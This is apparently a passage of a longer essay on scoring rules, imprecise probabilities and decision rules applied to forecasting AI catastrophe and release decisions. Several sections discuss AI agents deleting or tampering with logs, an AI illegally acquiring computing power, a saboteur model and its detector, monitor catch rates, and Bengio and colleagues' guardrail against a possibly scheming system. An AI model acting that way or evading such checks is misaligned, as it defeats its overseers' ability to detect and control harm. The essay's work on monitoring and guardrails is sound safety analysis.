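A scoring rule gives each forecast a score based on the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. These are the scores for the calm and worried forecasters on a single question.

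| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

Both rules are strictly proper. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) explains this as meaning that an assessor expects the smallest penalty by stating his true probability. For the Brier score, suppose he believes b and reports r. His expected penalty is

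b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if he reports what he believes. Under some natural-looking rules, honest reporting doesn't minimize the expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an event had a 25% chance would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 25% and only 0.25 for reporting zero.

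Forecasters need to answer the same questions before anyone compares their scores, because the term b(1 − b) varies with a question's true probability. Even a perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 on a question with a true probability of 50%, and about 0.01 on one with a true probability of 1%. The 2013 paper, which assessed probabilities for a medical expert system, warns that the probabilities for a disease could score badly just because the disease doesn't present in a clear-cut way.

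### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that we can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

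The true probabilities in this example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. Averaged over all events, G's expected penalty exceeds F's by about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by each gap and squaring the result gives roughly their two figures.

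They also assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. If both answer the same questions instead, their penalties are identical on 99% of them, so luck on those questions cancels out. The same kind of calculation then gives a requirement of about 100,000 questions under either rule, of which about 1,000 have true probabilities below 1%. Choosing only rare events makes the test easier still. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, G's forecasts imply a 95% chance that at least one will happen. Almost certainly, none will.

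Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for events with hundreds of comparable cases, such as runs of a coding agent. It holds for AI takeover, which has no such set of cases. A forecaster's skill on other questions might not carry over to AI takeover either. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't change their minds about aliens.

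Underestimates are much easier to catch. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a rough range should report the higher end of it. More exactly, they say in a footnote, proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean. If a forecaster gives equal weight to one in a million, one in 10,000 and 1%, the honest report is 0.34%, about 34 times the median of 0.01%.

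### Marking a range

A forecaster with an imprecise prior would rather report a range, but it is hard to score wide ranges against narrow ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of ranges as imprecisely calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Suppose five of twenty events happen. A forecaster who said 20–30% every time passes, because 5 lies between 4 and 6. A forecaster who said 0–100% every time would pass however many events happened.

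We could try to fix this by applying the Brier score to some number inside the range.

| Report | Number scored | Penalty if event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 1–25% | Best in hindsight | 0.56 | 0.0001 |
| 1–25% | Worst in hindsight | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 1–25% | Midpoint | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 0–100% | Best in hindsight | 0 | 0 |
| 0–100% | Worst in hindsight | 1 | 1 |
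| 0–100% | Midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Scoring a range by its most accurate number means no forecast can beat 0–100%. Scoring it by its least accurate number rewards false precision, because a forecaster who believes 1–25% will always score better by reporting exactly 13%. Scoring it by its midpoint gives the forecaster no reason to fake precision or to report the range, since 1–25% and 13% get the same score. The 2013 medical paper turned its imprecise assessments into single numbers before scoring them, which avoids the problem by discarding the ranges.

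### Why no ordinary score rewards honest ranges

The problem extends beyond these three rules. A 2012 theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane shows that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and also that a set of probability functions can represent them. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views.

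In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a version with a clear definition of honesty. A scoring rule is proper if, under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, an honest report has an expected score at least as good as that of any other report. It is strictly proper if the honest report also has a strictly better expected score under at least one of those distributions. Singh, Chau and Muandet show that no strictly proper rule exists, and that any proper rule gives every forecast the same score.

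For a yes-or-no event, the reason takes only a few steps. Suppose a rule is proper, and compare the reports "10%" and "0–100%".

1. Someone whose honest belief is 0–100% must do at least as well by saying so as by saying "10%", whatever the probability of the event is.
2. Someone who believes exactly 10% must do at least as well by saying "10%" as by saying "0–100%". If the probability is 10%, the two reports therefore have equal expected scores.
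3. Plotted against the probability of the event, each report's expected score is a straight line. The line for "10%" meets the other at 10% and never rises above it on either side, so the two lines must be the same.

The same argument applies to any other number between 0 and 100%, so every forecaster gets the same score as someone who claims to know nothing.

Singh and colleagues also summarise a 2017 result by Miriam Schoenfield that any continuous rule either degenerates or fails to calibrate in natural decision contexts. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) defines scoring rules relative to a model of the data and a decision problem. It finds that proper scoring and calibration, which go together for single probabilities, need not do so for ranges. According to Singh and colleagues, this approach covers only pessimistic decision-makers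 and produces rules that are proper but not strictly proper.

All this depends on requiring honest reports to score best under every distribution in the set. A forecaster who could weigh those distributions against each other could rank any two reports, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Randomising the decision-maker's rule

Singh and colleagues get that weighing from the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on monitoring an AI agent, and pays a forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the value the decision produces. The company tells him that, after he reports a range of probabilities, it will draw a weight w at random between 0 and 1 and act on the probability that lies a fraction w of the way up his range.

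If he believes 1–25% and reports it, the company plans for 13% when the draw is w = 0.5 and for 25% when it is 1. If he reports 1–13% instead, then for every draw above zero the company plans for a lower probability than it would have with his honest range, and he expects a smaller payment. Averaged over the draws, he therefore expects a strictly larger payment from reporting honestly.

The randomness is essential because if the company announced that it would always use the midpoint, reporting "13%" or "1–25%" would lead to the same spending and the same payment, and he would have no reason to report the range.

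In practice, the method asks a lot of both sides:

- The forecaster has to let the drawn weight settle his own indecision. If he privately treats every bet as though the probability were 13%, he does best by reporting exactly 13%.
- Each probability needs its own best action. Spending can vary continuously, but a safety board that can only release a model or hold it back would do the same thing at 2% as at 3%.
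- Every weight needs some chance of coming up, so the company might plan for 1% or 25% on the same report. It could use the draw only to calculate the payment, but it would then have to know how an action it didn't take would have turned out.
- Somebody has to observe the outcome and pay the forecaster.

A developer might meet these conditions for the rate at which an agent deletes logs, but nobody could meet the last one for human extinction. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, explores a related approach, applying strictly proper scoring rules to sets of probabilities under three decision rules for imprecise beliefs.

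Measuring how far apart two ranges are is easier than scoring them, because it doesn't require an outcome. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) defines a family of such distances. In a simple case with one yes-or-no event, the distance is the larger of the gap between the lower ends and the gap between the upper ends, so ranges of 1–25% and 10–60% are 35 percentage points apart. This distance could show whether two experts' forecasts had moved closer together, but not which expert was more accurate.

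### Reciprocal scoring and shared bias

Reciprocal scoring, the method used in the 2022 tournament, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so it doesn't need an outcome. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, the inventors' defence assumes that forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no better way to predict what others will say. Each forecaster then tries to estimate the truth because they expect the others to do the same.

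The method does not correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 0.3%, but all the participants have read the same books and estimate it at about 3%, with small individual errors. Taking the median removes most of the individual errors but leaves the tenfold overestimate. It would not correct a shared underestimate either.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the first tournament has weakened the second assumption for later tournaments. A new participant can look up the published medians of 3% and 0.38%, adjust them slightly for recent news, and expect others to do the same. Estimates might then converge even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

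### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
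|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

One general improvement in language models probably lay behind all four results, so they are not independent. Together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor closer to that of a single result, two to four, than to the factor of about 65 that independent results would give. None of the results bears directly on whether capable AI would harm people.

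The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts closer than the superforecasters' for AI but further off for climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These opposite results in the two fields help to explain why the two groups scored about equally well overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

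Individual participants did much better than members of the public but did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change formula would also be right about AI takeover every time until a takeover happened, so its success here is little evidence about that risk. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend formula.

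Participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament had correlations close to zero with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, but the forecasts of the most accurate quarter of participants don't clearly support either the calm or the worried forecaster. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

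### Conditional trees and the value of a question

Most questions on forecasting sites were not written to settle disputes about catastrophe, so McCaslin and colleagues used the interviews described earlier to look for better ones. They asked each person to name informative events, usually at three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and to estimate the probability of extinction if each event happened. The answers form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how a precursor would change the final forecast. A precursor is an observable earlier event to which rival forecasters give different probabilities.

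The researchers ranked the resulting questions by value of information, which depends on both how likely an event is and how much it would change the forecast. One simple measure is the expected fall in the Brier penalty on the final question, such as whether humanity goes extinct, as a share of the original expected penalty.

| Precursor | Its probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
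|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, barely relevant | 50% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| Unlikely, quite alarming | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Very unlikely, extremely alarming | 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 1.2% |

The second is the best question to ask, although the third would be the biggest shock.

The study's superforecasters made snap judgements on all 75 questions, then spent about 20 minutes on each question on a shorter list. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Learning the answer to a popular question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence would remove only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

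A question about an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" scored 3.55%. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Both the superforecasters and the concerned experts ranked it first among the questions due in 2030. It also ranked first in an early round for how much disagreement it was expected to resolve, though colleagues of the researchers stood in for the concerned experts that time.

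These rankings are based on only a handful of respondents. One person's strong opinion raised the score of the disempowerment question, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. Value of information also measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they could be wrong to do so.

### Agreeing beforehand what a precursor means

Suppose the calm forecaster gives a 10% probability to an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources by 2030, and the worried forecaster gives it 60%. If it happens, the odds on the worried forecaster's account relative to the calm forecaster's rise by a factor of 6 (60/10). If it doesn't, the odds shift toward the calm forecaster's account by a factor of 2.25 (90/40). An onlooker who had trusted them equally would then give the worried forecaster's account a probability of 86%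 in the first case, and the calm forecaster's 69% in the second.

This result concerns the precursor, so to learn about catastrophe from it, the forecasters must also say beforehand what the precursor would imply. In *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which uses the $100 million example, Blee-Goldman argues that rivals must agree on the direction in which the precursor should move their forecasts, as well as agreeing that a catastrophe would require it. Here are two versions of the calm forecaster's view, each consistent with his overall 1%.

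| | Worried forecaster | Calm, expects more danger | Calm, expects a crackdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk if the precursor happens | 35% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

In the first version, both forecasters raise their estimates if the acquisition happens. The onlooker, who starts at 13%, moves to 31% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. In the second version, the ratio of the worried forecaster's odds of catastrophe to the calm one's goes from 33 to about 540. She would have outscored the calm forecaster on the precursor by a factor of 6, but they would disagree more than before about catastrophe.

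Writing the numbers down in advance at least stops either of them from choosing an interpretation afterwards, as people could after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It also shows where they disagree about crackdowns. They could look for a separate precursor to crackdowns, such as how governments respond to smaller incidents. They still need a way to detect the event, since a system that can steal $100 million of computing power might also be able to hide the theft.

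The clearest resolved AI milestone is the Mathematical Olympiad question from the 2022 tournament, which favoured the experts by a factor of 3.7, but the tournament's published results don't connect it to any agreed change in the risk of extinction. The questions from the conditional trees start to come due in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters update as they said they would. One of their questions, due by 2050, is whether developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI after it shows power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking. The Hugging Face break-in involved hacking, but OpenAI's pause in training is not obviously an attempt to disable or destroy an AI, so forecasters could disagree about whether this precursor has already happened.

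## Choosing an action when the priors disagree

A company usually has to decide about a release before any such question is settled. Suppose its safety board can only narrow the probability p of serious misbehaviour to between 1% and 25%, and it has three options. The losses below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Option | Loss without misbehaviour | Loss with misbehaviour | Expected loss | At p = 1% | At p = 25% |
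|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 100 | 100p | 1 | 25 |
| Deploy later with safeguards | 5 | 25 | 5 + 20p | 5.2 | 10 |
| Cancel | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Cancelling is worse than safeguards at every p in the range, because it becomes the better option only above 50%. Deploying now beats safeguards only when p is below 6.25%, where 100p equals 5 + 20p. The board therefore only has to agree on whether p is above or below 6.25%, but the calm forecaster's 1% and the worried forecaster's 25% are on opposite sides of that line.

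### Rules for choosing with a range

Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the credal set. Here it rejects cancelling and permits either of the other two options. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares maximality with several other rules, including E-admissibility, which keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set.

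The two rules agree about this table but can differ. Suppose the company adds a limited release with losses of 3 and 63, giving an expected loss of 3 + 60p. E-admissibility rejects it because it is not the best option at any p. Maximality keeps it because it beats waiting for safeguards when p is below 5% and beats deploying now when p is above 7.5%. Keeping it is hard to defend, since tossing a fair coin between deploying now and waiting for safeguards has an expected loss of 2.5 + 60p, which is lower at every p.

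Other rules reduce each option to a single number. The worst-case rule compares each option's highest expected loss in the range and selects safeguards. The best-case rule compares the lowest and selects deploying now. A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected losses. With a weight of h on the highest, deploying now scores 1 + 24h and safeguards score 5.2 + 4.8h, so the rule selects deploying now if h is below about 22%. In this table, choosing h is the same as choosing the p that lies a fraction h of the way up the range.

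Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one at the same p. At 1%, deploying now is best, the safeguards option has a regret of 4.2, and cancelling has a regret of 14. At 25%, the safeguards option is best, deploying now has a regret of 15, and cancelling has a regret of 5. The rule therefore picks the safeguards option, whose largest regret is 4.2.

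| Rule | Deploy now | Safeguards | Cancel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | keeps | keeps | rejects | Either of the first two |
| Worst case | 25 | 10 | 15 | Safeguards |
| Best case | 1 | 5.2 | 15 | Deploy now |
| Hurwicz, h = 50% | 13 | 7.6 | 15 | Safeguards |
| Minimax regret | 15 | 4.2 | 14 | Safeguards |
| Arithmetic mean, p = 13% | 13 | 7.6 | 15 | Safeguards |
| Geometric mean, p = 5% | 5 | 6 | 15 | Deploy now |

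The choice of rule therefore affects the decision much as the choice of prior would have. New evidence would also change the decision at different points under each rule. Under minimax regret, the board would switch to deploying now if the top of its range fell below 11.5%. Under the worst-case rule, it would switch only if the top fell below 6.25%, and it would cancel the project if the top rose above 50%. Under minimax regret, it would choose safeguards even for a range of 0 to 100%, where the largest regrets are 10 for safeguards, 15 for cancelling and 85 for deploying now.

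### Manski's case for minimax regret

When partial identification leaves a planner with only a range of possible values, Manski argues for minimax regret, which needs no prior over that range. The worst-case rule needs no prior either, but it ranks options only by their worst results, without comparing them to how well the alternatives would have done in the same circumstances.

He gives formulas for two treatments, A and B. A's average benefit is known only to lie between L_A and U_A, and B's between L_B and U_B. If the planner gives everyone A, the largest possible regret is U_B − L_A, which occurs when A's benefit is at its lower bound and B's is at its upper bound. If everyone gets B, the largest possible regret is U_A − L_B. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the treatment with the smaller maximum regret.

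Suppose the "treatments" are two monitors for AI agents. Monitor A catches 50% to 70% of serious incidents, and the newer monitor B catches 30% to 95%. The worst-case rule picks A, because its lowest catch rate is 50%, compared with 30% for B. Minimax regret picks B, because A's catch rate could be up to 45 percentage points below B's (95 − 50), while B's could be at most 40 points below A's (70 − 30).

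A planner who can divide the agents between the monitors can do better than either. The share that minimax regret assigns to B is

(U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

which here is 45/85, or 53%. The largest regret then falls to about 21 points, whichever monitor turns out to be better. Similarly, the company in the release decision could offer its system to 22% of customers now and to the rest later with safeguards, which would lower its largest regret from 4.2 to 3.3. But this works only if the damage is proportional to the number of customers. If a single copy of the system could do the full $100 million of damage, releasing it to 22% of customers could be as dangerous as releasing it to all of them.

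Evaluators can also use regret to decide how strict a safety test should be. Manski showed in earlier work that a rule's regret is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes. Conventional hypothesis tests ignore that loss and usually allow a 5% chance of one kind of error and a 10–20% chance of the other. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of delaying a system whose p is 1%, which would cause a loss of 4.2, and a 20% chance of letting through one whose p is 25%, which would cause a loss of 15. The regrets are 0.21 and 3. Swapping the error rates makes them 0.84 and 0.75, so the largest regret falls from 3 to 0.84.

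Manski and two co-authors have applied minimax regret to climate policy. Dozens of research groups run different climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify the best one, so Manski and his co-authors kept all the credible models rather than averaging their projections. This is easier for climate than for AI takeover, because the climate models share the same basic physics.

He calls the resulting choice "reasonable" rather than optimal, and it accounts only for possibilities the planner has thought to list. Adding an option can also change how the rule ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes a much wider release that would gain $20 million without misbehaviour and lose $200 million with it. The largest regrets become 18.8 for deploying now, 23 for safeguards and 25 for the wider release. The board therefore switches from safeguards to deploying now, even though it doesn't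 choose the wider release. Someone who wanted an early release could exploit this by proposing even riskier alternatives.

### Reasons to keep a range

A board with a single best guess for p could ignore most of these rules and minimise its expected loss. One argument for keeping a range comes from an example by Daniel Ellsberg, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite.

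The worst-case rule fits these choices if blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. It favours red over blue, because red has a probability of 1/3 and blue's could be 0. It also favours "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", because the first has a probability of 2/3 and the second's could be as low as 1/3. The encyclopedia also gives a rival explanation, which is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage. Many people choose this way, but that doesn't show that they are right to.

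A better argument starts from the philosopher Mark Kaplan's distinction between being indifferent and being undecided. A one-year pause in training the largest AI models, for example, would give safety researchers more time but might let less careful developers catch up. Suppose a forecaster's evidence is consistent with the pause lowering the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points, and also with the pause raising it by two. If he were indifferent between pausing and continuing, he would prefer the pause once it became slightly cheaper, but if he is undecided, a saving of a few million dollars leaves him undecided. A single probability can't represent being undecided, because it always makes either one option better or the two exactly equal.

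Someone who prefers a best guess can reply that a forecaster should state how much his probability is likely to change with further research. Other people can then see how fragile the guess is. But if the forecaster has to choose today, he still acts on the guess as if it were firm.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because no plausible rule connects a range of probabilities to reasonable choices. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. She knows that both are coming, cares only about the money, and won't change her opinion of H in between.

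| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Elga considers an agent who is offered two bets on the same event. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, so taking both guarantees $5. If the agent has a precise probability for the event, she accepts A when it is below 60% and B when it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. If her probability is instead a range from 10% to 80%, maximality applied to each bet separately lets her reject both and miss the certain $5. Elga finds this irrational, though he admits that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Rejecting both bets loses her no money, although the example is sometimes compared to a guaranteed loss.

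The problem comes from the rule and can arise even when everyone's beliefs are precise. Suppose a board accepts a bet only if every member agrees, and one member's probability is exactly 10% while another's is exactly 80%. The second vetoes bet A, the first vetoes bet B, and the board misses the same $5. Elga's conclusion wouldn't prevent this, because it allows two rational people to have different precise probabilities on the same evidence. So even if he is right about individuals, a board with calm and worried members still needs a rule for acting together.

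One solution is to apply maximality to whole plans. At every probability, accepting both bets is better than rejecting both, so this rules out rejecting both. The drawback is that someone who has already turned down A must then accept B, although she could have refused B if it had been offered alone. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

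Elga also considers acting on the midpoint of the range, which here is 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. He objects that it is strange for evidence to determine a precise price if it is too vague to determine a precise probability.

Elga later acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule avoids his argument. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because A alone has a worst-case expected loss of $5 and the pair guarantees a gain of $5. If she rejects A, she will also reject B, because B alone has a worst-case expected loss of $7.50. Looking ahead, she is therefore choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, so she accepts A and then B.

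### Paying to avoid information

The worst-case rule has a different problem. Elga notes in his corrections that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen in the earlier example, where a laboratory tossed a coin to choose which of two models to train as a saboteur, and a detector's accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

Suppose a company can scrap model A, gaining 12 if A is the saboteur and losing 8 if A is honest. It chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. Before anyone runs the detector, the probability that A is the saboteur is exactly 50%, so scrapping A has an expected gain of 2. If the detector flags A, that probability could be as low as 30%, and scrapping A has a worst-case expected loss of 2. If the detector flags B, the worst-case expected loss is 6. The company will therefore keep A and gain nothing whatever the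 detector reports, so it should be willing to give up almost 2 to avoid seeing the result.

This objection applies to updating every distribution separately and then using the worst case, not to the range alone. If the company could commit in advance to scrapping A whatever the detector reported, it would keep its expected gain of 2. Under maximality, it would still be free to scrap A after seeing the result.

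### Arbitrary ends and wide ranges

Critics also object to the beliefs themselves, asking why the range should run from exactly 1% to exactly 25%. Someone who can't defend 13% as a best guess may find two precise limits no easier to defend. Elga mentions that the limits might be vague too, but then there are no exact numbers to put into a rule such as minimax regret.

The exact limits of a range often don't matter, though. In the release decision, maximality gives the same answer for any range that starts below 6.25% and ends between 6.25% and 50%. Similarly, a best guess doesn't need to be exact, since any p between 6.25% and 50% favours safeguards. People using either approach can check whether the decision depends on digits they can't defend.

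A wider range is a more serious problem because it may not rule out any option. If the board's range ran from 1% to 60%, cancelling would be best at the top of it, and maximality would permit all three options. This could happen with almost any action whose effects extend far into the future. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post that shares Elga's title, accepts his conclusion and therefore dismisses an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to another.

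However, an unwelcome conclusion is not evidence for a precise probability. If the evidence supports no range narrower than 1% to 60%, choosing 13% would hide the problem without solving it. Whether the range gives any guidance also depends partly on the decision rule. Safeguards are still the best choice under minimax regret for that range, because their largest regret is 4.2, compared with 14 for cancelling and 45 for deploying now.

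Any sensible choice is the best one for some value of p. Deploying now is best below 6.25%, and the safeguards option is best from there to 50%, so a board that picks either is acting as if p were in the matching range. Defenders of a best guess can cite this, but it doesn't tell the board which probability to act on.

### Bounding harm over every plausible theory

A guardrail is a check that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest basing this check on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm on the committee is always at least as high as the right member's, while an average can be too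 low if that member is in the minority.

The guardrail drops the least plausible theories. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of itself and those above | Probability of harm |
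|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 90% |

With α at 10%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and the bound on harm is 1%. The bound rises to 20% with α at 5% and to 90% with α at 1%. The average over all four theories is 3.8%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time, provided that the true theory has a prior above zero and α is less than δ times that prior. The main step is to show that if a theory is true, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, however long the data continue. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays above α. This is enough for the guardrail to keep the true theory, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1.

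The guarantee still depends on the prior. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%. If the system really is scheming, the calm forecaster's prior of 1% requires α to be below 0.05%, while the worried forecaster's 25% requires only that it be below 1.25%. Whoever sets α doesn't know which theory is true, so they need a minimum prior for every theory that might be true. If the true theory isn't among the theories considered, its prior is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply.

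The guardrail can also stay cautious forever. If tests can't distinguish scheming from honesty, the calm forecaster's probability of scheming remains at 1%, well above his cutoff of 0.05%, so the guardrail keeps the scheming theory. If that theory gives some action a 50% chance of causing harm, the bound for that action stays at 50% or higher, however many tests the system passes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The levers could work in 1,024 equally likely ways, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward, while with α close to 1 it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used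 the average probability of harm. An episode could last 25 pulls, so even a 10% limit on the risk of each pull would allow a 93% chance of an explosion.

Keeping several theories could help with an agent that might tamper with its logs. Under one theory, harm might mean that an incident happened, and under another, that the logs recorded one. While the logs are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so a guardrail with a small enough α is very likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

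*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this caution to ambiguous safety rules. Its proposed guardrail gives a warning if the probability of harm passes a threshold, or if an action would plausibly be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This could produce many false alarms, depending on which interpretations count as reasonable.

A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies more on a single posterior. It describes an AI that only makes predictions and has no stake in their consequences. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer. The paper proves that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose answers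 would cause serious harm despite the guardrail.

That result measures harm using the posterior that the predictor is meant to approximate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior or too little data, and they exclude harm caused by such honest mistakes. Suppose an action is harmful only if another system is scheming, and the evidence can't settle whether it is. A predictor with a 1% prior on scheming might allow the action, while one with a 25% prior might block it, even though both are honest.

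### Infra-Bayesian learning

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that averages over ordinary uncertainty, for which an agent can justify a prior, and applies the worst-case rule to Knightian uncertainty, for which it can't. If the safety board thought the calm and worried forecasters equally likely to be right, it could average their figures and get an expected loss of 7.6 for safeguards. If it had no basis for weighting them, it would use the worse figure of 10.

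The theory also changes how an agent updates, which can remove the reason to avoid information. Ordinary updating discards the outcomes that an observation rules out, whereas infra-Bayesian updating adds their value to a running total so that later choices stay consistent with the plan made before the observation. In the saboteur example, the company originally planned to scrap model A whatever the detector reported, for an expected gain of 2, and it would keep to that plan after seeing the result.

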